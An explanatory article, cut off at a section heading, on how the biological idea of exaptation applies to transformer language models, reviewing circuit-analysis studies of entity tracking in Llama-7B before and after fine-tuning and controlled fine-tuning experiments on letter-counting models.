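# Exaptation and reuse of pretrained mechanisms in neural networks

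## What exaptation means, and how the idea applies to a trained network

Exaptation is a term from evolutionary biology for a feature that evolved for one role, or for no role, and now serves another. Feathers are the standard example, since they may have kept animals warm long before any animal used them to fly. The idea is useful for studying neural networks because engineers train large language models (the programs behind chatbots) in several stages, and a part that formed in one stage can do different work after the next.

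Suppose engineers train a model to predict text, then train it further to mark grammatical errors in students' essays. A researcher finds a component in the finished model that carries the subject's number, singular or plural, forward to where the verb comes. When the researcher switches the component off, the model no longer marks "the keys on the table is" as wrong, which shows that the component helps to mark errors. It may have formed during the second stage because it helps with that task. But it may well have formed during the first, because a model also predicts text better if it gives "are" a high probability after "the keys on the table". The researcher's test would give the same result either way.

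### Adaptation, exaptation and spandrel

Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, observed that biologists used the word "adaptation" in two ways. George Williams reserved it for features that natural selection built for the role they now perform. Walter Bock applied it to any feature that helps an organism survive and reproduce, however the feature arose. The two usages differ on an example of Darwin's. The bones of a young mammal's skull have not yet fused, and the open seams between them ease its birth. Young birds and reptiles have the same seams but hatch from eggs, so easing birth can hardly be why the seams first arose. Bock would call the seams in mammals an adaptation for birth, but Williams would not.

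Gould and Vrba gave each case its own word. An adaptation is a feature that promotes fitness and that selection built for its current role. An exaptation also promotes fitness, but it evolved for some other use, or for none, and came into its current role later. Some colleagues preferred Bock's broad usage because anyone can test what a feature does today, while its history is often lost. Gould and Vrba replied that a hard question is still a question, and they named the evidence that would answer it for feathers: a small running dinosaur, ancestral to birds, with feathers on it. (Palaeontologists have since dug up feathered dinosaurs that could not fly.)

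Their account of feathers follows a common scenario, which they do not claim is true. In this scenario, feathers first evolved as insulation. Selection then enlarged and arranged the feathers on the arms because they made the forelimb better at trapping insects. Birds later used these large feathers to fly, and further changes to feathers, bones and nerves improved their flight. *Archaeopteryx*, the earliest known bird, was thoroughly covered in feathers but had a skeleton fit for only the simplest flight, as one would expect if the feathers came first. The African black heron also uses its wings to fish, spreading them forward over shallow water like an umbrella. Its wings do not seem to differ from those of related species that never fish this way. The heron's wing is therefore an adaptation for flight and an exaptation for shading water, while the inherited habit of spreading it is an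 adaptation for fishing.

So the label depends on both the feature and its role, and the same wing can have both labels. A feature that takes on a new role will seldom be perfect for it, and selection then modifies it. Gould and Vrba call these modifications secondary adaptations and hold that biologists can, in principle, distinguish them from the original exaptation.

A feature need not have had an earlier use to become an exaptation. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, used the architectural term "spandrel" for a biological feature that arose as a by-product of something else. In architecture, a spandrel is the tapering triangular space left where two rounded arches meet at a right angle. Any dome that rests on rounded arches has these spaces. In St Mark's in Venice, artists filled each of the four with an evangelist above and a man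 pouring water below, and the pictures fit so well that a visitor could think the spaces were made for them. A biological spandrel is defined by how it arose, so it may never do anything useful. If it does come into use, it is an exaptation from then on.

The spotted hyena shows how easy it is to accept a by-product explanation too quickly. The female has an enlarged clitoris and a false scrotum, which hyenas inspect when they greet each other. The zoologist Hans Kruuk inferred that these organs evolved for the greeting. Gould and Vrba proposed instead that selection favoured large, dominant females with high levels of male hormones, and that the hormones produced the anatomy as a side effect. Measurements from 1979 fitted this proposal. Male and female spotted hyenas had similar hormone levels, while in the two related species studied, the females had much lower levels and ordinary anatomy.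 Yet Gould and Vrba admitted that the causation could run the other way, with selection for the organs raising the hormones. *Consciousness at sea* (2025) cites a general warning from the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd that a by-product explanation has to trace the developmental mechanism linking the by-product to the selected trait, and can't be adopted just because other explanations fail.

The vocabulary was controversial at first but has since entered biology textbooks, according to *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* (2012). Larson, Stephens and colleagues (2013) find in *Exapting Exaptation* that exaptation has been more successful as an idea about technology than about organisms.

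### Two senses of "function"

Philosophers have found a similar split in the word "function". On one reading, called etiological (from the Greek for "cause"), a thing's function explains why the thing is there. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Biologists use the word this way when they say that the function of a zebra's stripes is to deter biting flies. Garson points out that this sounds odd, because an effect of the stripes seems to explain its own cause. The explanation makes sense if it refers to past zebras, whose stripes kept flies off and so helped them to breed, which is why today's zebras have stripes. In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander (1991) defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection selected it. Millikan's account in *In Defense of Proper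 Functions* (1989) is broader and also covers words, customs and tools. Roughly, a thing has the function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists because those earlier things did F.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejected the assumption that functions in natural science explain why a part is there. He argued that they explain what the containing system can do. An assembly line, for example, can make a product because each station can do a simpler task and the tasks follow in a certain order. A station's function is whatever it does that, according to this explanation, helps the line make the product. More formally, x functions as a φ-er in a system s, relative to an analysis A of how s manages to ψ, if x can φ in s and A correctly explains the ψ-ing partly by x's capacity to φ. If the line makes two products, one worker's skill may have a function in making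 one but not the other. This kind of function is called causal-role function, and it does not depend on the part's history.

Cummins describes a case in which an object has a function in one sense but not the other. A building falls into ruin, and a large fragment of stone lands upright in a mosaic of the zodiac. For centuries the local people tell the time by its shadow. In an analysis of how they tell the time, the stone functions as the pointer of a sundial. By Wright's formula it has no such function, because its shadow is not the reason it is there. A visitor who inferred the stone's origin from its use would wrongly conclude that someone had built a sundial.

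Each sense of function handles a case that the other has trouble with. Millikan notes that a diseased heart still has the function of pumping even though it cannot pump, which is hard to explain if function depends on present capacities. Her own account has the strange result that if molecules came together by accident into an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would have no proper function, because it would have no history. In the essay-marking model, the component's causal-role function is to supply the subject's number for detecting errors. Its etiological function depends on why training produced it, and may be to help predict verbs.

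### The parts of a transformer and how training shapes them

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers containing attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted average of the information there, and adds the result to the current position. An MLP block transforms the information at each position separately.

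Attention heads and MLP blocks add to the vector at each position rather than overwriting it, so the vector is a running sum, called the residual stream. In the usual arrangement, a vector x leaves a layer as x plus the outputs of that layer's heads and MLP block. This makes a transformer's internals unusually open to experiment, because a later component can draw on the output of any earlier one, and a researcher can remove or replace one term in the sum and leave the others alone.

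What each head and block computes depends on the model's weights, which number in the billions in a large model and start at random values. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of how bad the predictions are. For a single token the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 only about 0.11. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss L would change if that weight grew slightly. In its simplest form a gradient step then moves every weight w a little way downhill:

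w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size. Training repeats this on one batch of text after another.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, produces a base model by training a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Some models get no further training, while others are fine-tuned, which means that training continues from the base model's weights on narrower data or with a new objective. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a form of fine-tuning in which engineers train a separate network, the reward model, to stand in for human reviewers, then use its scores to guide further training by reinforcement learning. Because a fine-tuned model begins as an exact copy of its base model, with the same attention heads in the same places, researchers can compare the two part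 by part.

### Finding out what a component does

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is causally responsible for a behaviour. Suppose the behaviour is the choice of "are" over "is" after "The keys on the table", and suppose the log-probability of "are" exceeds that of "is" by 4, which makes "are" about 55 times as probable. After "The key on the table" the difference is −4. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

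Ablation switches a component off or replaces its output with the average of that output over many texts. If ablating one attention head reduces the difference on the plural sentence from 4 to 0.5, the choice depends heavily on that head. This does not show that the head carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural, since it might supply something else that the choice needs.

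Activation patching tests this. The researcher runs the model on the singular sentence, but replaces the output of the head in question with the output it produced on the plural sentence. If the difference moves from −4 to 3, the head's output must carry grammatical number, because everything else that went into the run came from the singular sentence. Path patching narrows the test to a single connection. Every later component can read the head's output from the residual stream, so the researcher gives the plural version to only one later MLP block and the singular version to all the other components. If "are" still scores higher than "is", the connection from the head to that block belongs to the circuit. Finally, the researcher ablates everything outside the proposed circuit and measures how much of the original difference remains. If 3.6 of the original 4 remains, the circuit's faithfulness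 is 90 per cent.

A circuit found in this way is the kind of analysis Cummins had in mind, with attention heads and blocks in place of the stations on an assembly line. It establishes causal-role function. Weaker evidence does not establish even that. A researcher can often train a small program to recover from a model's vectors whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, but Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) stress in *Use and usability* that information can be present, relevant and easy to recover without the system using it. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

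Interventions can also mislead. Ablation can miss a component that has a backup. Cummins made this point about kidneys. A person with two healthy kidneys does not need the left one, but it still filters blood. Removing or swapping part of a network also puts the network in a state it did not encounter in training, so Saphra (2023) cautions in *Interpretability Creationism* that the resulting erratic behaviour may be poor evidence of how the intact network works.

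### From natural selection to gradient descent

To apply the biological concept to a trained network, one can treat components and circuits as the traits, the loss as the measure of fitness, and the training data and objective as the environment. Several philosophers have drawn this analogy. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection and bases the function of a configuration of weights on its role in reducing the loss. Older teleological theories leave room for this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, their proponents usually accept natural selection "or … some other similar process" as a source of functions.

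Natural selection works on a population of competing variants, some of which leave more offspring, whereas a training run changes a single set of weights step by step, with no rivals. Whether this difference matters depends on an existing dispute in the philosophy of biology. Buller distinguishes two versions of the etiological theory of function. In the strong version, selection among variants is part of what a function is. The weak version, which he prefers, requires only that a trait's effect helped ancestors survive and reproduce. A head in a network can satisfy a counterpart of the weak version if it lowered the loss and later steps preserved or enlarged it for that reason. Learning within one lifetime may be a closer match to training than evolution is, and Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that Millikan's theory already covers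 traits that arise that way.

The gradient is also directed. Mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs, and selection sorts them afterwards. A gradient step computes, for every weight at once, which way to move to do better on the current batch. So "it formed because it lowered the loss" can be taken more literally for a network than "it formed because it improved fitness" can for a wing. But not everything in a network is an adaptation. The weights move together, so a change that helps one prediction can alter much else. Nothing reliably removes what has stopped being useful either, because a weight with no influence on the loss has a gradient of zero and stays where it is unless the engineers have added a separate pressure that shrinks idle weights. Saphra therefore expects trained models to contain vestigial features, like the human tailbone, and side effects of training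 that never had a function.

A third mismatch is that engineers change the data and the objective between stages, all at once and on a known date. Environments change too, but seldom so cleanly. The functions that training confers may change along with the data. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) relates a suggestion by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that pretraining on text alone gives a model no functions directed at the world, whereas later training that aligns its outputs with the facts may do so. For the study of exaptation the sharp boundary is a convenience, because it turns "which came first?" into a question about two files. Engineers can save a copy of the weights, a checkpoint, as often as they like, and the feathered dinosaur that Gould and Vrba had to hope for is then sitting on a disk. Saphra urges researchers to run their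 analyses on several checkpoints from the course of training as well as on the last one. (A component can change its role within a stage as well, since language models early in pretraining work mostly from short runs of words and show richer linguistic patterns later.)

Gould and Vrba's claim that every exaptation arises at random with respect to its later effect applies only partly to trained networks. It holds for the gradient during pretraining, which depends on the current text and not on anything that comes after. It fits the engineers' choices less well, because they pretrain models in order to fine-tune them and keep the recipes whose models have fine-tuned well before. Many training runs together form something like a population, and the engineers have foresight, which evolution lacks.

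Applying exaptation to a network also requires describing a component's role specifically. If the role is just to lower the loss on the next token, every useful part of a base model has the same role, and none could change roles before fine-tuning. The idea is useful only if we specify which predictions a component improved when it formed, such as the choice of verb after a plural subject.

### Four outcomes of further training

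When further training makes a model better at something, four different things may have happened inside it. The table describes them for the attention head that carries a subject's grammatical number.

| Outcome | What further training does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | Makes an existing mechanism better at the role it already had | The head still serves the choice of verb, and now does so across longer gaps between subject and verb |
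| Repurposing | Gives an existing component, or an existing direction in the residual stream, a new role | The head's output now triggers a mark for a wrong verb |
| Extension | Adds components that do the same job as an existing mechanism | Two more heads begin to carry the subject's number |
| Construction | Builds a mechanism that the earlier model lacked | No part of the base model carried the number; now a head does |

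Only repurposing is exaptation in the strict sense. Strengthening is the change people most easily mistake for it, because training also keeps an old part and builds on it. But a bird whose flight feathers become better at flight has not exapted them. Similarly, if fine-tuning on legal prose, with its long sentences, makes the number head more reliable at choosing verbs, the head still has its original role, even though the data and perhaps the benchmark are new. Evidence that a fine-tuned model relies on a mechanism from its base model therefore shows reuse, but showing exaptation also requires evidence that the mechanism's role has changed.

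Whether a mechanism counts as repurposed can depend on how finely its role is described. "Choosing a verb" and "marking a wrong verb" are different roles, but someone who described both as "enforcing agreement" would see one role and count the essay-marking model as a case of strengthening. One way to decide is to look at the activity the mechanism contributes to, which is what changes for the heron, whose wing has the same shape in flight and in fishing. By this reasoning, a head can do exactly the same operation as before and still have a new role, if the operation now serves a different capacity of the model. Reasonable people could draw the line elsewhere, so a claim of repurposing should include the description of the role it relies on.

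A part can be repurposed even if it had no earlier use. Baker and colleagues observe that fine-tuning only needs the pretrained model to hold the right information in a usable format, even if that model never used it. If pretraining leaves a direction in the residual stream as a by-product and fine-tuning then connects it to the output, that direction would be a spandrel that became an exaptation. The outcomes can also occur together. Further training may give an attention head a new role and then tune it for that role, as selection did with feathers once birds flew, while also building new components downstream.

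Exaptation is different from shared use, in which one component serves several tasks in the same finished model. For example, the number head might help choose "are" over "is" and, a sentence later, "they" over "it". Such a head could have formed for verbs and later come to serve pronouns, or the reverse, or both tasks could have shaped it from the start. To tell these histories apart, a researcher needs earlier checkpoints, a training run without one of the tasks, or an argument that the head's present role reveals its origin. Researchers dispute this last kind of inference.

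## Entity tracking in Llama-7B before and after fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how fine-tuning affects entity tracking, the ability to remember what a text has said about the people and things in it. They identified the mechanism in Llama-7B and then looked for it in fine-tuned versions of the model. Fine-tuning on arithmetic had made the model better at recalling which object was in which box. They found that the improved models did this mostly with attention heads that Llama-7B already used for the task.

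### Seven boxes and four models

Each prompt describes seven objects in seven boxes, labelled with random letters, and ends with an incomplete sentence about one box. In the shortened example "The lamp is in Box R, the coin is in Box K, the shoe is in Box T. Box K contains the", the next token should be "coin". The objects never move between boxes, and a guess among the seven is right about 14 per cent of the time. Prakash and colleagues took the task from an existing benchmark but reversed the wording of its descriptions. The original form, "Box K contains the coin", lets a model find the earlier words that match the final sentence and copy what followed them.

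Vicuna-7B, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B are fine-tuned versions of the base model Llama-7B. Vicuna was trained on conversations users had shared online. Goat was trained on computer-generated arithmetic problems using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. FLoat was trained on the same problems, but with all its weights free to change. On 500 prompts about the contents of boxes, Llama's accuracy was 0.66 and Vicuna's was 0.67, while Goat and FLoat both reached 0.82. Their improvement is odd because the arithmetic problems had nothing to do with boxes.

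The gain of 0.16 is also limited to one kind of retrieval. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, retested Llama and FLoat on the original benchmark, with its original wording and its instructions to add, remove or move objects. For boxes that no instruction touched, FLoat scored 89 per cent and Llama 98. For boxes whose contents had changed, FLoat scored 5.9 per cent and Llama 4.3, and neither beat random guessing among the objects mentioned alongside the box. Extra mathematical training gave other models no consistent benefit either, although large amounts of extra training on code did help.

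### The circuit in the base model

Prakash and colleagues found the circuit by path patching. They paired each of 300 prompts with a scrambled version that had different objects, labels and question, then passed activations from the scrambled version along one connection at a time. The score for a connection was

(p_patched − p_original) / p_original

where p is the probability of the correct object. The most negative scores mark the connections that the answer depends on most. The search worked backwards, first finding the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that feed those, and so on. It produced 90 heads, and 72 remained after the researchers dropped those that contributed less than 1 per cent. (A head counts once for each position where it acts, so a few heads appear in more than one group.)

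The circuit has four groups of heads, which are easiest to follow in the order in which they act on "Box K contains the":

- Five **structure readers** act at the first "K", in the description. They attend mostly to the words of their own clause, "the coin is in Box K".
- Twenty **position detectors** act at the second "K", in the question. They attend back to the first "K" and pick up information from the structure readers about where the clause comes in the list.
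- Seven **position transmitters** act at the final token, "the". They attend to the second "K" and bring the position forward.
- Forty **value fetchers** also act at the final token, mostly in later layers. The position determines where they look, so they attend to "coin" and copy it to the output.

One sentence in the paper swaps the names of the detectors and the transmitters, but its appendix assigns them as above. The word "coin" travels directly from its own token to the end of the prompt, without passing through either "K". In a separate test that supports this, the researchers blocked the final token from attending to particular earlier tokens. The early layers depended on the label in the question and the later layers on the object, while blocking a random token did no harm.

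With every head outside the circuit replaced by its average output, Llama still scored 0.66, a faithfulness of 1.00. Random sets of heads of the same size scored almost zero. Removing the 40 value fetchers reduced the circuit's accuracy to zero but left the full model at 0.19, so other heads can compensate slightly for their loss. The researchers left all the MLP blocks in place, so "the circuit" here is a set of heads plus every MLP block.

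### How masking identified what the heads carry

Path patching shows which heads matter, but not what information they pass on. To identify that information, Prakash and colleagues used desiderata-based component masking, a method from *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023). A desideratum is a prediction of what the model should answer after patching if the patched heads carry a certain kind of information.

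Suppose the original prompt is the one about the lamp, the coin and the shoe, but asks about Box R, so that the answer is "lamp". The replacement activations come from a second prompt, in which a belt is in Box M, a fork in Box P and a drum in Box V. There are three predictions to test:

| If the heads carry | The second prompt asks about | The patched model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| The object | Box P, which holds the fork | "fork", which is not in the original prompt |
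| The label | Box K, which it has not mentioned | "coin", which is in Box K in the original |
| The position | Box V, the third box | "shoe", the third object in the original |

Testing every combination of heads would take far too long, so the method learns which ones to patch. It gives each head i a number Wᵢ, where 1 leaves the head alone and 0 replaces its output, and uses gradient descent to minimise

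−(logit of the predicted answer) + λ Σ (1 − Wᵢ)

The logit is the model's raw score for a token before the scores become probabilities. The second term (λ = 0.01) penalises each replacement, so the mask converges to a small set of heads that together produce the predicted answer.

All 40 value fetchers carried the object. Most of the other heads carried position, including 5 of the 7 transmitters and 14 of the 20 detectors. The structure readers responded to none of the tests, and their name describes only where they attend. The researchers concluded from these results that Llama finds the object mainly by its place in the list.

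"Position" seems to mean something like "the second box-and-object pair" rather than a word count. Adding filler text before the list, or extra words between an object and its box, made little difference to how well the transmitted position worked in another prompt. Adding another box-and-object pair at the start made it work less well, as did changing "is in" to "is not in". Even in the best of these variants, patching the transmitters produced the predicted answer only 38 per cent of the time, so other kinds of information may also play a role.

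### The same heads after fine-tuning

The fine-tuned models have the same heads in the same places as Llama, so Prakash and colleagues could keep the 72 heads from Llama's circuit in each fine-tuned model and ablate the rest. They also ran new circuit searches in Goat and FLoat and tested the circuits they found in all four models. The table gives the accuracies.

| Model | Full model | Llama's circuit (72 heads) | Goat's circuit (175 heads) | FLoat's circuit (175 heads) |
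|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Goat | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| FLoat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The paper's main claim is that primarily the same circuit performs the task before and after fine-tuning. Llama's circuit scores 0.73 in Goat, a faithfulness of 0.89. Because Llama was already fairly good at the task, a circuit that had not improved at all would still have scored 0.66, a faithfulness of 0.80. The relevant figure for explaining the improvement is therefore the rise from 0.66 to 0.73. This is 0.07 of the 0.16 that Goat gained, or a bit less than half. In FLoat, the rise is 0.06.

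The rest depends on heads outside the original circuit. Goat's own circuit has 175 heads and recovers 0.81 of the model's 0.82 accuracy. Prakash and colleagues describe it as approximately a superset of Llama's circuit. Of Llama's 72 heads, 54 recur in the same groups in Goat, and the same number do in FLoat. Masking showed that the enlarged groups still carry the same information, with objects in the value fetchers and positions in the detectors and transmitters. The researchers inferred that fine-tuning had added components to the circuit.

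The first problem with this inference is that the searches differed in size. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to keep, and the researchers started with 90 heads in Llama and 200 in Goat and FLoat. The structure readers appear to grow from 5 heads in Llama to 39 in Goat, but the researchers had also raised the limit on that group from 5 to 40. A search of the same size in Llama might have found a larger circuit there too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that circuit searches in general can return different circuits depending on the threshold, the metric and the wording of the prompts.

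The other problem is that Goat's circuit scores 0.77 in the unchanged Llama (top row of the table), higher than Llama's own circuit or the whole model. So many of the additional heads were presumably already useful for this task before any arithmetic training. Prakash and colleagues suspect that Llama also has heads that work against the correct answer, and that ablating everything outside the circuit removes them. If so, fine-tuning may have improved the model partly by suppressing these heads, which is neither strengthening nor extension. FLoat's circuit raises Llama's score much less, to 0.69, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement this suppression could explain.

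### Patching from one model into another

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to find which step had improved. Ordinary activation patching takes the replacement activations from the same model run on a different text, whereas this method takes them from a different model run on the same text. They ran Goat on a prompt, recorded the outputs of one group of heads, and substituted them for the outputs of the same heads in Llama. They then did the same with FLoat.

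Replacing the value fetchers' outputs in Llama with those from the fine-tuned models raised its accuracy to match theirs. Doing the same for the position transmitters also improved accuracy substantially. Fine-tuning could have changed how these heads encode information, which would have left Llama's later layers unable to use the new outputs. The improvements are good evidence that the encoding stayed the same.

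The result for the value fetchers is weaker evidence about where the improvement happened, because these heads come last in the circuit and their output is essentially the answer. Copying that output from Goat includes the benefit of all of Goat's earlier computation, including any better position information. The result for the transmitters is more informative, because after that patch Llama still has to find the object with its own value fetchers, and it does so more often. Llama's fetchers could therefore already use a better position signal than they were getting.

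We also can't determine from the patching how much of the gain came from old heads and how much from additional ones, because the patched heads came from the larger circuits and included many that were not among Llama's original 72. For Goat's value fetchers, 56 heads were patched.

### Strengthening, extension and exaptation

The clearest change is that the original 72 heads work better in the arithmetic models, where they still perform the same functions in the same order. No test removed the MLP blocks, so they may account for some of the improvement.

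Fine-tuning probably also extended the mechanism. Heads outside the original circuit account for more than half of the gain, and the heads in the larger circuits perform the same functions as those in the original. But the unequal searches and the 0.77 make it doubtful that fine-tuning added close to a hundred heads, and some of them may have been part of the mechanism before fine-tuning.

Neither change is exaptation in the strict sense, because the mechanism has the same role before and after fine-tuning. In both cases, it finds the contents of a given box as described in the text.

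The published lists of heads contain one hint of repurposing, since five value fetchers in Llama appear among the position transmitters in Goat. This may only reflect how the search sorted the heads, because both groups act at the final token. Masking also showed that only 15 of Goat's 28 transmitters carry position, and the paper doesn't list which, so the five may not be among them. In FLoat, which was trained on the same arithmetic data, four of the five are still value fetchers.

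Fine-tuning on arithmetic made these heads better at finding objects in boxes. One explanation is that the heads also help with arithmetic, perhaps by retrieving the right number from earlier in a calculation, and that the gradient improved them for that reason. This would be an exaptation, because the heads would have taken on a new role in arithmetic, with the improvement in their old role as a side effect. The study did not look for this, but one could test it by ablating the circuit in Goat and in Llama while each model does sums. The study is also limited to a task that the base model could already do fairly well, so it doesn't show what happens when fine-tuning targets something the base model does badly.

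### Later work on how models bind and retrieve

Researchers have since learned more about binding, the way a model links an object to its box or a person to an attribute. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and found a two-step retrieval like that of the transmitters and fetchers. They call the general pattern a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the address, is stored with the payload, which is the content the model may need later. The other, the pointer, goes to the token where the model will need the payload. Attention matches the pointer to the address and copies the payload to that token.

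The main experiment used stories in which one character fills a container with beer and another then fills a second container with coffee. The correct answer to the question was "coffee". The researchers replaced the vector at the final token with one from a story whose answer was "tea", the first drink in that story. When they did this at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. When they did this after layer 56, it answered "tea". The vector must therefore have contained the drink's place in the order first, and the word itself only in later layers.

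Position does not explain everything, however. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on lists of up to 20 pairs, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". They found three mechanisms:

- The **positional** mechanism works out which clause the question is about and retrieves the answer from that place in the list.
- The **lexical** mechanism looks for the word that is bound to the one in the question, so a question about Ann leads to the food bound to "Ann".
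- The **reflexive** mechanism uses a pointer that leads straight to the answer's own token.

Models need the reflexive mechanism when the answer appears in the text before the word the question mentions. If the question is who loves pie and "Ann" comes before "pie", the token "Ann" cannot contain information about "pie", because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

Position worked well at the start and end of a list but explained only about 20 per cent of the answers in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula combining all three mechanisms to the answer probabilities of one small model, with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating every answer as equally likely. That score somewhat understates how well position predicts the answers, since a formula that used position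 alone but let it blur into neighbouring places scored between 0.69 and 0.84.

The Llama study's prompts put the object before the label, as in "the coin is in Box K", and models use the reflexive mechanism in that arrangement. The masking tests could not have detected it, because they all took their replacement activations from a prompt with different objects, and a pointer to an object that isn't in the text retrieves nothing. A missed reflexive mechanism may be one reason why patching the position worked only about a third of the time. This gap in the tests also weakens the claim that fine-tuning left the circuit's functions unchanged, since arithmetic training could have shifted the balance between position and reflexive pointers undetected. Such a shift would not be exaptation, though, because both mechanisms retrieve the object in a given box.

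Other studies give further reason to treat the number of heads with caution. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same four groups in CodeLlama-13B, a model with extra training on code. When a prompt adds an object to a box partway through, the model retrieves that object with largely different detectors and structure readers, but encodes its position in the same way. So different heads in one model can do the same job even without further training. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studied prompts in which two boxes swap contents. In one Gemma model, 38 of the 672 heads were enough for an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model. The model keeps the original pairings and applies the swap only when it reaches the question.

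The position signal may also be part of a richer code that represents relations. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts that give several facts about each entity, such as where a person was born and where they live now. They found that models represent the answers in a grid, with one direction for the entity and another for the relation. Moving an activation along one of these directions changed the answer accordingly. A task with seven boxes and one object in each would reveal only one dimension of such a grid.

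Few of these studies compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Jeon and Strube (2025) do so in *Entity Tracking in Small Language Models*. They found that fine-tuning small models with a variant of LoRA greatly improved performance on tasks about entities and made the models attend more to the relevant tokens. This is consistent with fine-tuning strengthening an existing mechanism, although more attention to a token does not by itself show that the model uses that token differently.

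In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied how binding mechanisms first arise by training small networks from scratch. In one task, the network read a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to answer "tall". To test whether it had linked each name to its attribute with an abstract tag, they swapped the tags and counted how often the answer switched. The answer always switched if any token could serve as a name or an attribute during training, but only 44 per cent of the time if each token always had the same role. It switched 23 per cent of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens, and nearly always with larger vocabularies. A network without attention heads also learned to use such tags.

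Networks therefore seem to form a general binding mechanism when their data are too varied for them to rely on patterns tied to particular words. Ordinary text is varied in this way, since any name can go with almost any description. Llama's circuit thus plausibly formed during pretraining because retrieving such pairings helped to predict text, which would make it an adaptation for the role it still has in Goat. But Li and Webb's networks learned only one task, so they show what is enough to produce such a mechanism, not what happened in Llama. Finding that out would require checkpoints from Llama's own pretraining.

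## Compiled programs, grammars and arithmetic: what fine-tuning changes in controlled settings

Researchers do not need checkpoints from pretraining if they start from a model whose mechanism they already know, either because they wrote it or because they chose the data that produced it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, did this with small models that count letters. Fine-tuning usually left the original counting mechanism in place and added a small step on top.

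### Models that count letters

Some of these models had no training before fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues used Tracr, which translates a short program directly into transformer weights, to build a model that counts how often "a" occurs in a string. The model has three layers with one attention head each. They then fine-tuned it to count "b" instead.

Other models, with about 3 million weights each, learned to count from data. Their training strings came from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that replace one symbol with others at random until only letters remain. In a typical problem, the model had to count how often a given letter occurred in the last 40 positions. The researchers varied the share of these problems that were about "b" during pretraining, from 0.1 to 30 per cent. They then fine-tuned the models only on problems about "b".

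They also planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data. For the grammar models, these strings always contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could get the number of "b"s by counting the "a"s and adding one. This method gives wrong answers on other strings, so it is easy to test whether a model has learned to count "b"s. Adding one is an example of what Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, a small and localised transformation of something the model could already do.

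### Removing the wrapper

Grammar models that had rarely counted "b"s in pretraining took the shortcut and stopped giving correct answers about "a". To test whether the old ability remained, the researchers deleted the neurons that seemed to interfere most with counting "a"s. If fine-tuning had used a low learning rate (the step size in the gradient formula), deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability, and accuracy on "b" fell. Deleting so few neurons is very unlikely to have created the ability to count "a"s, although choosing neurons for the hoped-for result can bias the test in favor of the hypothesis.

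The researchers also tried reverse fine-tuning, which means retraining the model on its original task. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning to count "b"s, models that had often counted "b"s in pretraining relearned to count "a"s within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had rarely counted "b"s in pretraining needed about 3,000. A control model, which had learned to count "b"s but not "a"s, needed 4,500 steps and the higher of two learning rates. The wrapper appeared in the models that needed about 3,000 steps, only about a third fewer than the control, so for wrappers the deleted neurons are better evidence than the relearning speed.

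In a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues took models that write short children's stories, fine-tuned them in six ways to stop writing plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again. After the fine-tuning, four of the six had not really stopped, and one of these still put a twist in 69 per cent of its stories. The fair comparison is between the other two and a control model pretrained without twists, because all three put twists in 12 per cent of their stories before retraining. After 300 steps of retraining, the two models reached 69 and 81 per cent, and the control reached 44 per cent. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Almost every percentage in the results is a multiple of one sixteenth, so each may rest on as few as 16 stories.

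### When the original ability changed

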